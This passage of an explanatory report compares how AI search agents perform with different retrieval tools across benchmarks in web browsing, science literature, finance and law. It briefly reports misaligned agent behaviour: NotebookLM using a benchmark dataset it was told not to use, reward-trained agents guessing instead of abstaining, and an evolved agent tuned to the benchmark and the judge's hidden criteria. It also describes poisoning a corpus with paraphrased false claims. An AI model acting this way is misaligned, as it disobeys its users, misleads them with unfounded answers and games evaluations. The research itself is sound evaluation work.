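Agents also used less than a third of the supporting evidence they retrieved, from 24.7% for GLM 5.1 to 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2. Evidence counted as used if it appeared in the agent's reasoning or final answer within three rounds.

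Starting from a guess can be a reasonable way to search, because BrowseComp questions describe their answers so vaguely that a person would also have to propose candidates and check them. How agents react when a candidate fails matters more. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) gives the invented example of a question about a cosy ramen shop near Tokyo station with a red lantern outside. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 might both try Ichiran, a well-known chain. When they can't match it to the clues, GPT-5.5 tends to drop it and return to the question, while Opus 4.7 keeps searching for Ichiran.

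The low rate of evidence use is also hard to interpret, because each question has about six evidence documents and an agent has little reason to mention a page that confirms what it has already established. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) uses a stricter definition, counting a wrong answer as a failure to use evidence only if the agent had retrieved a document sufficient to derive the right one.

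### Questions about recent events

To keep memory out of the score, LiveBrowseComp uses 335 new questions that each depend on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. The facts come from databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports matches and earthquakes, and the researchers left out widely reported events. One sample question asks for the title of an art film about diaspora made by two production companies, one named after a budgeting method in which every cycle starts from zero. The answer is *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute film released in March 2026.

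Three annotators tried each candidate question for LiveBrowseComp with web search. The researchers discarded questions that any of the three solved within 30 minutes, as well as questions that older pages could answer. A separate group of people then tried questions from LiveBrowseComp and BrowseComp, spending at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions and 30% of the BrowseComp questions.

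Without search, every model scored below 2% on the new questions. The next table gives the scores with web search, averaged over four attempts.

| Model | BrowseComp (%) | LiveBrowseComp (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3 | 41.4 | 27.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 40.0 | 27.0 |
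| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4 | 38.3 | 23.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6 | 30.5 | 30.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0 | 28.5 | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 | 13.8 |

The researchers describe the drop as roughly 25 to 40 points, which fits nine of the eleven models. They also argue that BrowseComp rankings no longer reliably predict performance. DeepSeek v3.2 rises from last place to sixth, and GLM 5.1 falls from fourth to seventh. But the two rankings are still similar, with a rank correlation of 0.74 (1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones). The correlation between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart is 0.87. Most of the disagreement comes from DeepSeek v3.2. Without it, the scores in the table give a correlation of about 0.92.

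The matching human results suggest that the new questions aren't simply harder, but they don't show that the loss of memorized answers explains the whole drop. All the agents used the same search service, which may cover obscure pages from the last few weeks less well than older pages. If memory were the main cause, models that could answer more BrowseComp questions from memory should also have lost more points. MiniMax M2.5's closed-book score on the older questions was more than twice Kimi K2.5's (44.5% against 19.7%), but its drop was only 2.3 points larger.

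The benchmark's protection against answers from memory is also temporary. Its questions rely on facts from early 2026, so models trained since then may know some of the answers.

### Three responses to a failed search

An agent whose search has failed can answer from memory, take an answer from an irrelevant document, or abstain. A plain accuracy score can't distinguish the last two. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) measured all three using 257 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, and 300 from HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one Wikipedia article.

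The agent attempted each question twice. In the first run, it searched an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. In the second, a filter removed every passage that came from an article holding the answer or that contained the answer's text. The tool replaced these with the next-best passages, so the agent still received the usual number of results. Any correct answer in the second run had to come from memory.

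The table gives the results for Natural Questions. The first three columns of figures are for the run with the evidence removed, and the last is for the run with the full index.

| Model | Correct from memory (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) | Correct with full index (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.6 | 52.9 | 0.4 | 54.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 0.8 | 46.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.8 | 50.6 | 15.6 | 43.6 |
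| Qwen3-32B | 5.8 | 69.6 | 21.4 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.3 | 79.0 | 15.2 | 31.5 |
| Search-R1 | 5.1 | 94.2 | 0.0 | 38.5 |

The rows don't add up to 100% because some runs ended without an answer, including about 29% of Sonnet 5.5's. The scoring required an exact text match, so some answers marked wrong were probably correct but worded differently.

Without the evidence, Opus 5.5 kept much of its accuracy, while Search-R1 lost most of its own and never abstained. Across the agents, 65% of wrong answers copied a phrase from an irrelevant passage the tool returned. Most of these models were therefore misled much more often than they abstained.

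Chandradevan and colleagues then replaced the irrelevant passages that agents saw after a failed search with a short message stating that the tool had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information. Qwen3-8B's abstention rate on Natural Questions rose from 15.2% to 90.7%. Opus 5.5 still almost never abstained, but its correct answers from memory rose from 41.6% to 46.3%, which suggests that the irrelevant passages had caused it to miss a few questions it could answer from memory.

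An instruction in the prompt had the opposite effect on Opus 5.5. When the researchers restored the ordinary search results and told the agent to answer "unknown" unless the results supported an answer, its abstention rate rose from 0.4% to 21.4%. Correct answers fell by almost as much, from 41.6% to 22.2%, while wrong answers fell only from 52.9% to 50.6%. On HotpotQA, the same instruction reduced correct answers by 12.3 points and wrong answers by 5.7 points.

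One sentence in the prompt nearly halved the number of questions Opus 5.5 answered correctly from memory, so the prompt difference in *LiveBrowseComp* is a serious concern. The benchmark's search prompt was less explicit about abstaining, but its wording could still explain some of the fall from 26.1% to 6.2%.

Training also affects whether agents abstain when evidence is missing. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of questions whose evidence Yang and colleagues had deleted. They then trained it with a reward for answers that exactly matched the correct one, and within 100 steps its abstention rate fell to between 3% and 14%, depending on the run. Wrong answers and abstentions both earned no reward, so guessing could only help. Search-R1 had the same kind of training, which probably explains why it never abstained in the table above.

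Agents can be misled even when the evidence is still in the corpus. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues added eight paraphrased copies of a false claim to a corpus that also held the true source. Agents switched to the false answer on 58% to 73% of the questions they had previously answered correctly, mostly because the copies pushed the true source out of the search results. For the three agents whose searches were checked, the share of searches that reached the source was 53% to 72% with one false copy but only 20% to 31% with eight. These agents gave the false answer 25% to 34% of the time when they reached the source and 70% to 85% of the time when they did not.

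An earlier paper, *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), found that models abstain less often when they are given retrieved documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, but GPT-4o's barely changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%.

Joren and colleagues call a set of documents sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question, even a wrong one. With insufficient documents, the leading models still answered 35% to 62% of the questions correctly. Many of these answers probably came from memory alone, but some combined memory with partial evidence. For example, one question asks which role an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* played in the series *Married... with Children*. A document listing the film's cast doesn't answer this, but it can be enough for a model that knows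 who appeared in the series.

In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), models became worse at recognising unanswerable questions over repeated searches, especially when the retrieved documents seemed to support an answer. Their ability to recognise these questions stayed steady when the documents indicated that no answer existed.

Some responses don't fit any of the three categories. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) tests how well agents summarise clinical evidence. Without access to the key review, agents mostly understated what researchers know. In 11 such cases, the agent accurately reported the studies it was allowed to see but fell short of the review's conclusion. The benchmark marks these answers down, although a careful human with the same studies might have written something similar.

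### When memory and retrieval compete

An agent can rely on what it already knows before a search fails, not only afterwards. In *The Library Theorem*, Mainen (2026) had GPT-4o-mini look up entries in a store of numbered pages. The model could consult an index of sections, then an index of the pages in one section, and then open a page. It did this well when the entries were random strings or plain numbers, but with encyclopedia facts about ordinary English words, its accuracy fell from 90% with 100 entries to 27% with 200.

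In most trials with 200 encyclopedia entries, the model never opened a page. It generated plausible answers from its training and kept making calls until it ran out of tokens. Nothing was wrong with the store or its index. Mainen concludes that the model skipped the reading because the content was familiar.

Familiarity can't fully explain the result, because the same model scored 90% to 100% on the same encyclopedia entries with one index instead of two. The more complicated lookup seems to have mattered too. Mainen repeated parts of the experiment with the much stronger GPT-5.4, but only with random strings, so it is unclear whether newer models have this problem.

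*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the reverse, in which search kept a model from using what it correctly remembered. Without tools, Qwen3-8B correctly answered a question about an obscure historical fact. With web search, its queries returned nothing useful and it gave up for lack of information. In another case, the search returned a wrong identifier, and the model used it in a calculation instead of the correct one it had recalled.

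These are individual examples, but Żywot and colleagues also found that direct access to tools lowered scores on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 44.9% to 39.9%, a difference of only about ten of the 198 questions, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 53.5% to 47.0%. The effect of tools also depended on the harness. Qwen3-8B scored 58.6% when it reasoned through a plan and delegated searches to separate helper agents, compared with 50.0% when it reasoned without tools.

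### What b measures

A second formula connects b to the closed-book score:

b = c·k + (1 − c)·g

Here c is the agent's closed-book score, and k is the share of its correct closed-book answers that it still gives after a failed search. Of the questions it missed closed-book, g is the share it gets right after a failed search, perhaps through a lucky guess or a partial clue. Using the closed-book score for b assumes that k = 1 and g = 0.

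The blocked results in *LiveBrowseComp* put k far below 1. Since g can't be negative, k can be at most b/c. If both tests used the same questions, this limit is 24% for the average scores and ranges from 9% for Kimi K2.6 to 40% for GLM 5.1. The prompts may account for part of this loss, so these values describe the whole setup, not just the effect of failed searches.

A low k also fits the GPT-5 results on BrowseComp-Plus, where the formula for S worked better with b = 0 than with b set to the closed-book score. The blocked tests didn't include GPT-5, but they show that other models can lose most of their closed-book accuracy when search finds no support. Chandradevan and colleagues noticed that Claude models often searched for an answer they had already guessed, so memory may help more by making searches succeed than by supplying answers when they fail.

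Using the wrong value for b can badly distort a comparison between tools. For the invented agent with a strong memory (b = 0.6), local retrieval led web search by 9 points. If 60% is only its closed-book score, and a quarter of those answers survive a failed search, b falls to 0.15 and the scores become:

- local retrieval: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.75
- web search: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.525

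The lead is now 22.5 points. Memory makes up for very few of the web tool's failures, although an evaluator who relied on the closed-book score would expect it to make up for most of them.

Each tool can also have its own b. If tools 1 and 2 have the same a, the difference between their scores is:

S₁ − S₂ = a(r₁ − r₂) + (1 − r₁)b₁ − (1 − r₂)b₂

Two tools that find the evidence equally often can still produce different scores if their failed searches look different to the agent. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026), for example, removed the supporting passages for 400 questions in each of three datasets and compared two search methods. One found passages related in meaning as well as wording, and the other let the agent set explicit conditions on the words a passage had to contain. The second method raised the average refusal rate from 76.7% to 82.8% and cut wrong answers from 12.8% to 8.3%. The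 researchers think repeated failures under exact conditions gave the agent a clearer sign that the evidence was missing.

If the remaining answers were all correct, b fell slightly, from 10.5% to 8.9%. A score that counts only correct answers would therefore make the second method look slightly worse, even though it led to about a third fewer wrong answers. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) found a similar pattern on five questions with no answer in the document. The agent still answered four of them with embedding search, two with BM25 and none with a simple grep tool. Five questions are too few to support a firm conclusion.

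Even evidence-blocked search doesn't measure b exactly. b applies only to questions on which the normal tool fails, while a blocked test usually covers every question. The questions on which the normal tool fails may involve more obscure subjects, which would make the blocked score higher than b. A normal search that fails may also find two or three of the six supporting documents, enough for a model to fill in the rest from memory. Blocking removes all six, which would make the blocked score lower than b.

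## Scientific literature: paper databases against web search

How often a search succeeds depends on the source, and scientific literature is a good field for comparing sources. Many computer science papers are on arXiv, a free online archive that programs can search directly. Web search services return many of the same papers, mixed with publishers' pages, blogs and news. Researchers have tested the same systems with specialist collections and with the open web, and the specialist collections don't always produce better results.

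### Writing a related-work section

*DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests systems on writing a research paper's related work section, which describes earlier papers and how the new one differs from them. A system gets the abstract of a recent paper, searches for earlier work and writes the section with citations. The main version uses 63 computer science papers from April to June 2025. The standard is the human-written sections in these papers, which cite 23 works on average.

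Each section gets seven scores between 0 and 1:

- Organisation is how often a judge model finds the section at least as well organised as the human-written one.
- Nugget coverage is the share of essential facts in the human-written section that also appear in the system's section.
- Relevance rate is the average relevance of the cited papers, which a model grades.
- Reference coverage is the share of the human section's important references that the system also found. A model decides which references are important.
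- Document importance divides the median citation count of the system's references by the median for the human section's references, with a maximum of 1.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that support at least one claim in their sentence.
- Claim coverage is the share of sentences in which the cited works support every claim. Works cited one sentence earlier or later also count.

The overall result is the geometric mean of the seven scores (the seventh root of their product), so one very low score lowers it a lot.

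In the main comparison, every system had to use arXiv's own search interface, and the researchers filtered out anything published after the paper in question. OpenAI's commercial research agent, Deep Research, had the highest overall score, 0.309.

### The same pipeline with three search tools

Patel and colleagues then changed the search tool in their own pipeline, DeepScholar-ref. In each of two rounds, a model writes up to two queries and summarises the results. A model then discards irrelevant papers and ranks the rest, and the pipeline uses those to write the section. In one version, GPT-4.1 filtered and ranked the papers and Claude Opus 4 did the other steps. In the other, Llama-4 Scout, an open model from Meta, did every step.

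The alternatives to arXiv were Parallel and Tavily, two companies that sell web search to developers of agents.

| Metric | Claude, arXiv | Claude, Parallel | Claude, Tavily | Llama-4, arXiv | Llama-4, Parallel | Llama-4, Tavily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 0.698 | 0.865 | 0.929 | 0.206 | 0.246 | 0.111 |
| Nugget coverage | 0.307 | 0.444 | 0.327 | 0.241 | 0.265 | 0.229 |
| Relevance rate | 0.610 | 0.675 | 0.550 | 0.436 | 0.559 | 0.532 |
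| Reference coverage | 0.152 | 0.160 | 0.070 | 0.103 | 0.114 | 0.030 |
| Document importance | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.008 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| Citation precision | 0.944 | 0.846 | 0.711 | 0.674 | 0.223 | 0.442 |
| Claim coverage | 0.895 | 0.781 | 0.578 | 0.851 | 0.543 | 0.676 |
| Geometric mean | 0.286 | 0.334 | 0.258 | 0.195 | 0.186 | 0.153 |

Parallel has the highest mean with Claude, and arXiv has the highest with Llama-4. Yet with both models, Parallel beats arXiv on the first five metrics and loses on the other two, which concern citations. The order of the means changes because Llama-4's citation precision fell by two thirds when it switched to Parallel, while Claude's fell by only a tenth.

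Perhaps arXiv results are easier to cite because each has an abstract that states the paper's claims. A web page may be longer and cover several subjects, and a weaker model may be more likely to cite it for the wrong sentence. Patel and colleagues don't test this.

With Claude, Parallel's geometric mean is 17% higher than arXiv's. More than half of that lead comes from document importance, where Parallel scored 0.017 and arXiv 0.009. Both scores are close to zero, but a geometric mean depends on ratios, so this difference affects it as much as a rise from 0.4 to 0.75 would. Without this metric, the means would be about 0.55 for Parallel and 0.51 for arXiv, a lead of about 8%.

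The organisation score depends little on finding the right papers. With Claude, Tavily had the best organisation score of the three tools but less than half of arXiv's reference coverage.

The choice of search tool can also change how systems rank. The Claude version of the pipeline scores 0.286 with arXiv, below Deep Research's 0.309. With Parallel it scores 0.334, which would put it first on a leaderboard that didn't distinguish between search tools.

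The reference scoring may also favour arXiv, because the three reference metrics count only valid arXiv links in the finished section. A system that cites the publisher's copy of a paper gets no credit for finding it. This rule may have lowered the scores of OpenScholar, a literature system that searches its own store of 45 million open-access papers. In the main comparison, OpenScholar covered more of the essential facts than any other system running on Llama-4 (0.278), but its relevance rate was 0.017. Parallel's reference coverage was 0.008 higher than arXiv's even under this rule, so its true coverage may be higher than the table shows. With only 63 papers, however, that difference could easily be chance.

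### Oracle retrieval

Patel and colleagues also ran the pipeline with oracle retrieval, giving it the important references from each human-written section. With Claude, the geometric mean was 0.808 using only the references on arXiv and 0.782 using all of them. Llama-4 reached 0.590 with the arXiv references.

These averages overstate the benefit of better retrieval. Reference coverage is the share of important references that the system found, and the oracle supplies exactly those references, so the score is 1.0 by construction. Document importance is also close to 1 because the references come from the same human-written section that sets the standard for citation counts.

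Without these two metrics, the Claude version averages about 0.64 with arXiv, 0.70 with Parallel, 0.59 with Tavily and 0.74 with either oracle. The oracle's lead over arXiv shrinks from roughly 0.5 to 0.1, and using Parallel instead of arXiv closes more than half of the remaining gap.

Nugget coverage better measures how much finding the right papers helps. With Claude, it rises from 0.307 with arXiv search to 0.528 with all the important references, which still leaves out nearly half of the essential facts. GPT-4.1 scored far higher with oracle retrieval on BrowseComp-Plus, but writing a related-work section requires many choices about what to include, and another human author might have chosen different facts.

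The list of important references is also uncertain. Eleven doctoral students checked the model's labels and agreed with them on 65.9% of the references. The model missed about half of the references the students considered important, so the oracle runs left out some papers that a specialist would have wanted.

### When keyword search beats embedding models

Switching from arXiv to Parallel changes both the document collection and the ranking method. In *SAGE*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also tested changing only the ranking method. Their benchmark has 1,200 questions about papers in computer science, natural science, healthcare and the humanities.

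Half of the questions have one correct paper. One of these asks for a paper from a major language-processing conference that cites 40 works, has a chart showing a specific increase in accuracy, and shares seven references with a named paper on pruning models. The other half ask for background reading on a research problem, and each has about 10 to 18 correct papers.

Hu and colleagues gave these questions to DR Tulu, an open research agent from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). It first searched the web, then a fixed collection of about 40,000 to 50,000 papers for each field. It searched the collection with BM25 or one of two retrievers built on language models, gte-Qwen and ReasonIR. The table gives the results with ten papers per search. For the background questions, the score is the share of correct papers found, with the two most relevant papers counting double.

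| Search tool | Single-paper questions (%) | Background questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 42.0 | 17.4 |
| Fixed collection, ReasonIR | 49.3 | 26.2 |
| Fixed collection, gte-Qwen | 63.0 | 33.0 |
| Fixed collection, BM25 | 81.2 | 30.7 |

DR Tulu's score on the single-paper questions rose by 39 points, nearly doubling, when it searched the fixed collection with BM25 instead of the web. That put it 9.5 points above GPT-5, a stronger agent, which scored 71.7% on the same questions with web search. But as with BrowseComp-Plus, the collections were easy to search because Hu and colleagues built them around the target papers, closely related papers and their references. The gain therefore doesn't show that specialist databases are generally that much better than the web.

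The three retrievers can be compared more directly because they searched the same papers. BM25 led on single-paper questions, whereas on BrowseComp-Plus every model did better with an embedding model. Hu and colleagues give several reasons for BM25's lead. DR Tulu writes queries as strings of keywords, while gte-Qwen and ReasonIR were trained on queries in ordinary language. Both also represent up to 32,000 tokens of a paper with one list of numbers, which can lose detail. ReasonIR also kept returning the same papers. With five results per search, it returned an average of two different papers, compared with three for BM25.

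In one example, the agent was looking for a paper that used physics-informed heuristics. ReasonIR returned papers with "physics-informed" in their titles, and the agent's later queries emphasized that phrase even more. The queries didn't drift this way with BM25.

Hu and colleagues tried to make papers easier to find by adding the venue, year, authors, citation count and eight keywords to the start of each paper. With five results per search, BM25's score rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, while the other two retrievers gained less than 2 points. This fits the keyword explanation, but the questions include venues and years, so the change also put some of their clues into the documents.

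Li and Zhao (2026), in *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, tested the effect of query wording more directly, using 540 questions that each describe one arXiv paper. They compared an agent instructed to search with the whole question against the same agent instructed to write short keyword queries. With keywords, the target paper appeared in the results for 88.1% of questions, up from 38.3%, but accuracy rose only from 17.8% to 24.6%. On 277 questions, the target appeared in the results of the agent using keywords, but the agent never opened it and gave a wrong answer.

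Li and Zhao then made the agent try to read a paper after each search before it could search again or answer. Accuracy stayed at 24.6%, as the agent got 60 questions right that it had previously missed and missed 60 that it had previously got right. It tried to read papers much more often, but the number of questions on which it tried to read the target paper rose only from 191 to 199.

Li and Zhao's search index used BM25, so their experiment shows that keyword queries suit word matching. Neither they nor Hu and colleagues tested whether embedding models would do better if agents wrote full sentences. Li and Zhao also can't confirm that the same model version handled every run.

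The search tool also affects which clues in a question matter most. With web search, DR Tulu lost the most accuracy when Hu and colleagues removed clues about a paper's figures and tables. With the fixed collection, it lost the most when they removed clues about related papers, possibly because the collection includes those papers by design.

### Google Search and Google Dataset Search

Google has a separate search engine for data, Google Dataset Search, which covers about 90 million datasets whose web pages carry machine-readable labels describing the data. Chen, Alrashed and colleagues (2026), in *Do Data Agents Need Semantic Metadata?*, ran a Gemini 2.5 Pro agent with this engine and with ordinary Google Search. The agent received 58 short queries, such as "air quality baltimore", and could return up to three datasets for each.

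| | Google Search | Google Dataset Search |
|---|---|---|
| Queries answered | 56 | 40 |
| Datasets returned | 164 | 112 |
| Highly relevant | 99 (60.4%) | 68 (60.7%) |
| Fully usable | 46 (28.0%) | 52 (46.4%) |

A result counted as fully usable if it was highly relevant, offered machine-readable data, and came from a page with a proper record of the dataset. The specialist engine did much better on this measure, mainly because it returned fewer unusable results. Over all 58 queries, it found only six more usable datasets than Google Search. Google Search found 31 more highly relevant results, but many were news articles, reports or charts rather than data files.

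The definition of "fully usable" also favours Dataset Search. Its index includes only pages that label their data for machines, which is close to the requirement for a proper record. The authors work at Google, which built both engines, and they acknowledge that the engines' ranking methods are undisclosed. The agent's instructions also differed slightly, since it added words such as "dataset" only to its Google Search queries.

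A company that wants an agent to download and analyze data might reasonably prefer Dataset Search, which returned fewer dead ends than web search but left 18 queries unanswered. Someone exploring a subject would miss a lot by using it alone. Chen, Alrashed and colleagues suggest trying Dataset Search first and using web search when it finds nothing.

### AstaBench: standard tools with a date limit

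Ai2's *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy et al., 2025) supplies search tools along with its questions so that differences between sources don't decide how agents rank. It has more than 2,400 problems in 11 benchmarks, five of them about scientific literature. The tools search a large collection of papers by keyword, title, author or passage of text, and can follow citations.

For most of the literature tasks, the tools return only papers from before a fixed date. The cutoff is 1 June 2025 for PaperFindingBench, which asks agents to find all the papers that fit a description. Without a cutoff, a query for papers that cite a famous article would return new ones every week, and they would be scored as wrong because the answer key doesn't include them. The cutoff also reduces search-time contamination by excluding later papers that discuss the benchmark. Telling agents to avoid such material may not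 be enough. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), the researchers told Google's NotebookLM not to use the benchmark's public dataset, but it found the dataset through open search and used it, so they didn't score that run.

A date limit on search does not affect what a model learned in training. A model that finished training after June 2025 may have been trained on later papers, or on the benchmark itself.

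Bragg and colleagues let developers enter agents that use other tools, but the leaderboard labels each agent by the tools it uses. "Standard" agents use only the supplied tools. "Custom interface" agents may search with their own software, but only in the same collection and with the same date limit. "Fully custom" agents go beyond these limits, for example by searching the web.

The next table shows some of the 2025 results on two search tasks. In the LitQA2 task, agents must find the biology paper that answers a question. ReAct is a simple general-purpose agent that alternates between reasoning and calling tools.

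| Agent | Label | PaperFindingBench (%) | LitQA2 search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asta Paper Finder | Custom interface | 39.7 | 90.7 |
| Asta v0 | Fully custom | 37.6 | 90.7 |
| ReAct with GPT-5 | Standard | 26.4 | 82.7 |
| You.com search | Fully custom | 7.2 | 36.0 |

Paper Finder, Ai2's own search agent, beat ReAct by 13.3 points on PaperFindingBench, although both searched the same papers. Paper Finder used older and weaker models than GPT-5, so its advantage must come from the software around those models.

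The "fully custom" label is less informative. Asta v0 combines several of Ai2's specialised agents, and its score and cost on the LitQA2 task are identical to Paper Finder's. It probably passed these questions to Paper Finder and has the label because of tools it uses on other tasks. If so, You.com is the only agent in the table that searched a different set of documents.

Results are more mixed on tasks that require written answers. On long answers to computer science questions, Ai2's Scholar QA scored up to 88.7% with a custom interface. Two fully custom literature services, Elicit and SciSpace, scored 85.5% and 84.6%, ahead of ReAct with GPT-5 at 79.8%. Bragg and colleagues attribute the strong results of all three specialised systems to their citation scores, the area where arXiv also did best in DeepScholar-Bench. On LitQA2's multiple-choice questions, ReAct with GPT-5 led with 82.7%,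 and the best fully custom agent scored 74.7%, but the test has only 75 questions, so the gap could be due to chance.

By 20 November 2026, an agent with standard tools also led PaperFindingBench. It scored 50.1%, compared with 43.3% for Paper Finder and 37.4% for the best general-purpose agent, ReAct with Claude Opus 4.7. An automated process developed the leading agent by repeatedly rewriting and testing its code (Borthwick, 2026, *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution*).

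Borthwick's agent and ReAct had the same search tools, so the 12.7-point gap between them comes from how they used those tools and from the choice of models. However, the process that developed the leading agent trained on 66 of the benchmark's own examples, and the agent tries to guess the judge's hidden criteria, so some of its lead may not carry over to other literature searches.

### Does the filtering favour the supplied collection?

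Bragg and colleagues kept only the 85 of LitQA2's original 199 questions whose target paper was available in full in Ai2's index before the date limit, because agents couldn't answer the others with the standard tools. This is fair to agents that all use those tools, because none of them could have read the missing papers.

Removing the questions whose papers Ai2 lacks is less fair to an agent with a different source. The supplied collection covers every remaining question by design, while another source may cover only some of them and gets no credit for finding the removed papers. Suppose Paper Finder's 90.7% holds for all 85 remaining questions and it would find none of the other 114 papers. It would then score 39% on the original 199 questions. If You.com found 36% of the removed papers, the same rate as on the remaining questions, it would score 36% overall, and the gap would shrink from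 55 points to 3.

This is an extreme case, because Paper Finder might find some of the missing papers from their titles and abstracts, and You.com might do worse on papers that are hard to obtain. But the calculation shows that we can infer little from the 55-point gap about how the two would compare on unfiltered questions.

Some PaperFindingBench queries are written to exercise the functions of Semantic Scholar, the paper database behind the standard tools, and their answer keys come from code that calls the same database. If Semantic Scholar has the wrong year for a paper, the benchmark marks an agent correct for repeating the error and wrong for finding the right year elsewhere.

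Paper Finder also influenced the choice of queries. The developers included some because it had failed on them, which counts against it. For others, they preferred queries on which it found fewer good papers when they switched off one of its components, which favours agents that work in a similar way. The number of correct papers is unknown for most queries, so the developers estimated it from Paper Finder's results, multiplied by between 2 and 10. The bias from this estimate is limited because any paper that the judge accepts counts towards an agent's score, whether or not Paper Finder found it.

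## Finance and law: removing the specialist databases

In AstaBench, every agent can use the same specialist search tools. Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional work, removed such tools from two of its own benchmarks to build the *Vals Web Search Index* (2026). Agents on the finance benchmark normally search EDGAR, where the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) publishes company filings, and agents on the legal benchmark normally search CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. Without these databases, web search was the agents' only source of outside information. Vals AI then ran tool swaps between different web search tools.

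The index therefore doesn't measure what the databases add. The same models' scores on the original benchmarks allow a rough estimate of that.

### Questions and grading

The index has 450 finance questions from the Finance Agent v2 benchmark. Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026) describes them as suited to an investment banking analyst in the second or third year, and most need several filings. A simpler question, from an earlier version of *Finance Agent*, was how Netflix's share repurchases in the last quarter of 2024 compared with a year before. The expert who answered it looked up Netflix on EDGAR by its ticker, opened two annual reports and found a fall of 79%, from 5,477,608 shares to 1,165,827. An agent with only web search has to find the same two reports among many other pages about Netflix.

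Each finance question has a list of weighted checks. Some are dealbreakers, which test facts or numbers that a satisfactory answer must get right. An answer that fails a dealbreaker scores zero. Otherwise, it earns partial credit for the checks it passes. A jury of three models grades the answers, and the nine question categories count equally towards the finance score.

The 208 legal questions come from Legal Research Bench. In one sample question, a Virginia freight company leased two refrigerated trailers. The trailers broke down, the manufacturer went bankrupt, and the freight company stopped paying the leasing firm. The agent must say whether the freight company may stop paying and whether the leasing firm is responsible for the defects.

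The lawyers who wrote each question listed the elements an answer must contain, about nine on average, and an answer counts as correct only if it contains all of them. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the original benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 85.4% of the available points but got 42.9% of the questions fully right under this "all-pass" rule. GPT-5.4 grades the answers, and in a test on 341 required elements, it agreed with the majority of three lawyers 87.4% of the time.

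The original benchmark also checks sources, and one invalid web address fails the whole answer. On the trailer question, Kimi K2.6 made 174 tool calls and met every requirement, but failed because it cited no legal authority.

### Results with web search alone

Vals AI tested four models with native search, the search tool supplied by the model's developer, and with Exa, an independent search service. It tested one model with Keenable, a second independent service. These are the results from October 2026.

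| Model | Search tool | Score (%) | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Keenable | 49.1 | $8.84 | 6 min 35 s |
| Claude Fable 5 | Exa | 48.5 | $3.48 | 5 min 52 s |
| Claude Fable 5 | Native | 46.9 | $4.37 | 12 min 22 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Exa | 45.2 | $18.97 | 8 min 51 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Native | 43.6 | $0.95 | 5 min 29 s |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Exa | 41.4 | $1.18 | 3 min 17 s |
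| Grok 4.5 | Exa | 38.8 | $0.58 | 1 min 41 s |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Native | 37.0 | $0.50 | 4 min 10 s |
| Grok 4.5 | Native | 35.5 | $0.99 | 2 min 17 s |

All four models scored higher with Exa than with native search, by 1.5 to 4.3 points. Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 also cost less with Exa, but GPT-5.6 Sol cost 20 times as much for a gain of 1.7 points. A few of Sol's runs with Exa made more than 1,000 searches. Search fees were a small part of the cost. With Keenable, they came to $0.41 of the $8.84, and most of the rest paid for the model.

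Vals AI also estimated the tool's effect separately for each field. In finance, Exa added 6.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.6 to 8.4. In law, the analysis found no detectable effect, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a difference of several points in either direction. For a question that agents answer correctly 38% of the time with native search, the interval for Exa runs from about 32% to 44%.

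Grading may also contribute to the contrast between the fields. In law, if a search tool helps an agent find seven of nine required elements instead of five, its all-pass score is still zero. In finance, a similar improvement can earn partial credit if the answer passes the dealbreakers.

Two of the nine finance categories accounted for more than half of Exa's gain. Scores rose from 36.0% to 54.1% on market analysis, which covers share price movements, and from 59.4% to 73.3% on earnings analysis, which compares company results with forecasts. Both often need information from outside company filings, so Exa's advantage may be mainly in finding news and market data. On financial modelling, agents scored about 18% with either tool.

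The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has invested in both the evaluator, Vals AI, and one of the companies it evaluates, Exa. The firm announced the first investment in *Investing in Vals*, and it led a $250 million funding round for Exa, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen-Backed AI Search Startup Exa Valued at $2.2 Billion* (2026). The results show no obvious favouritism, since Exa didn't come first and showed no benefit in law.

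### What the statistical model leaves out

For finance, Vals AI fitted this model:

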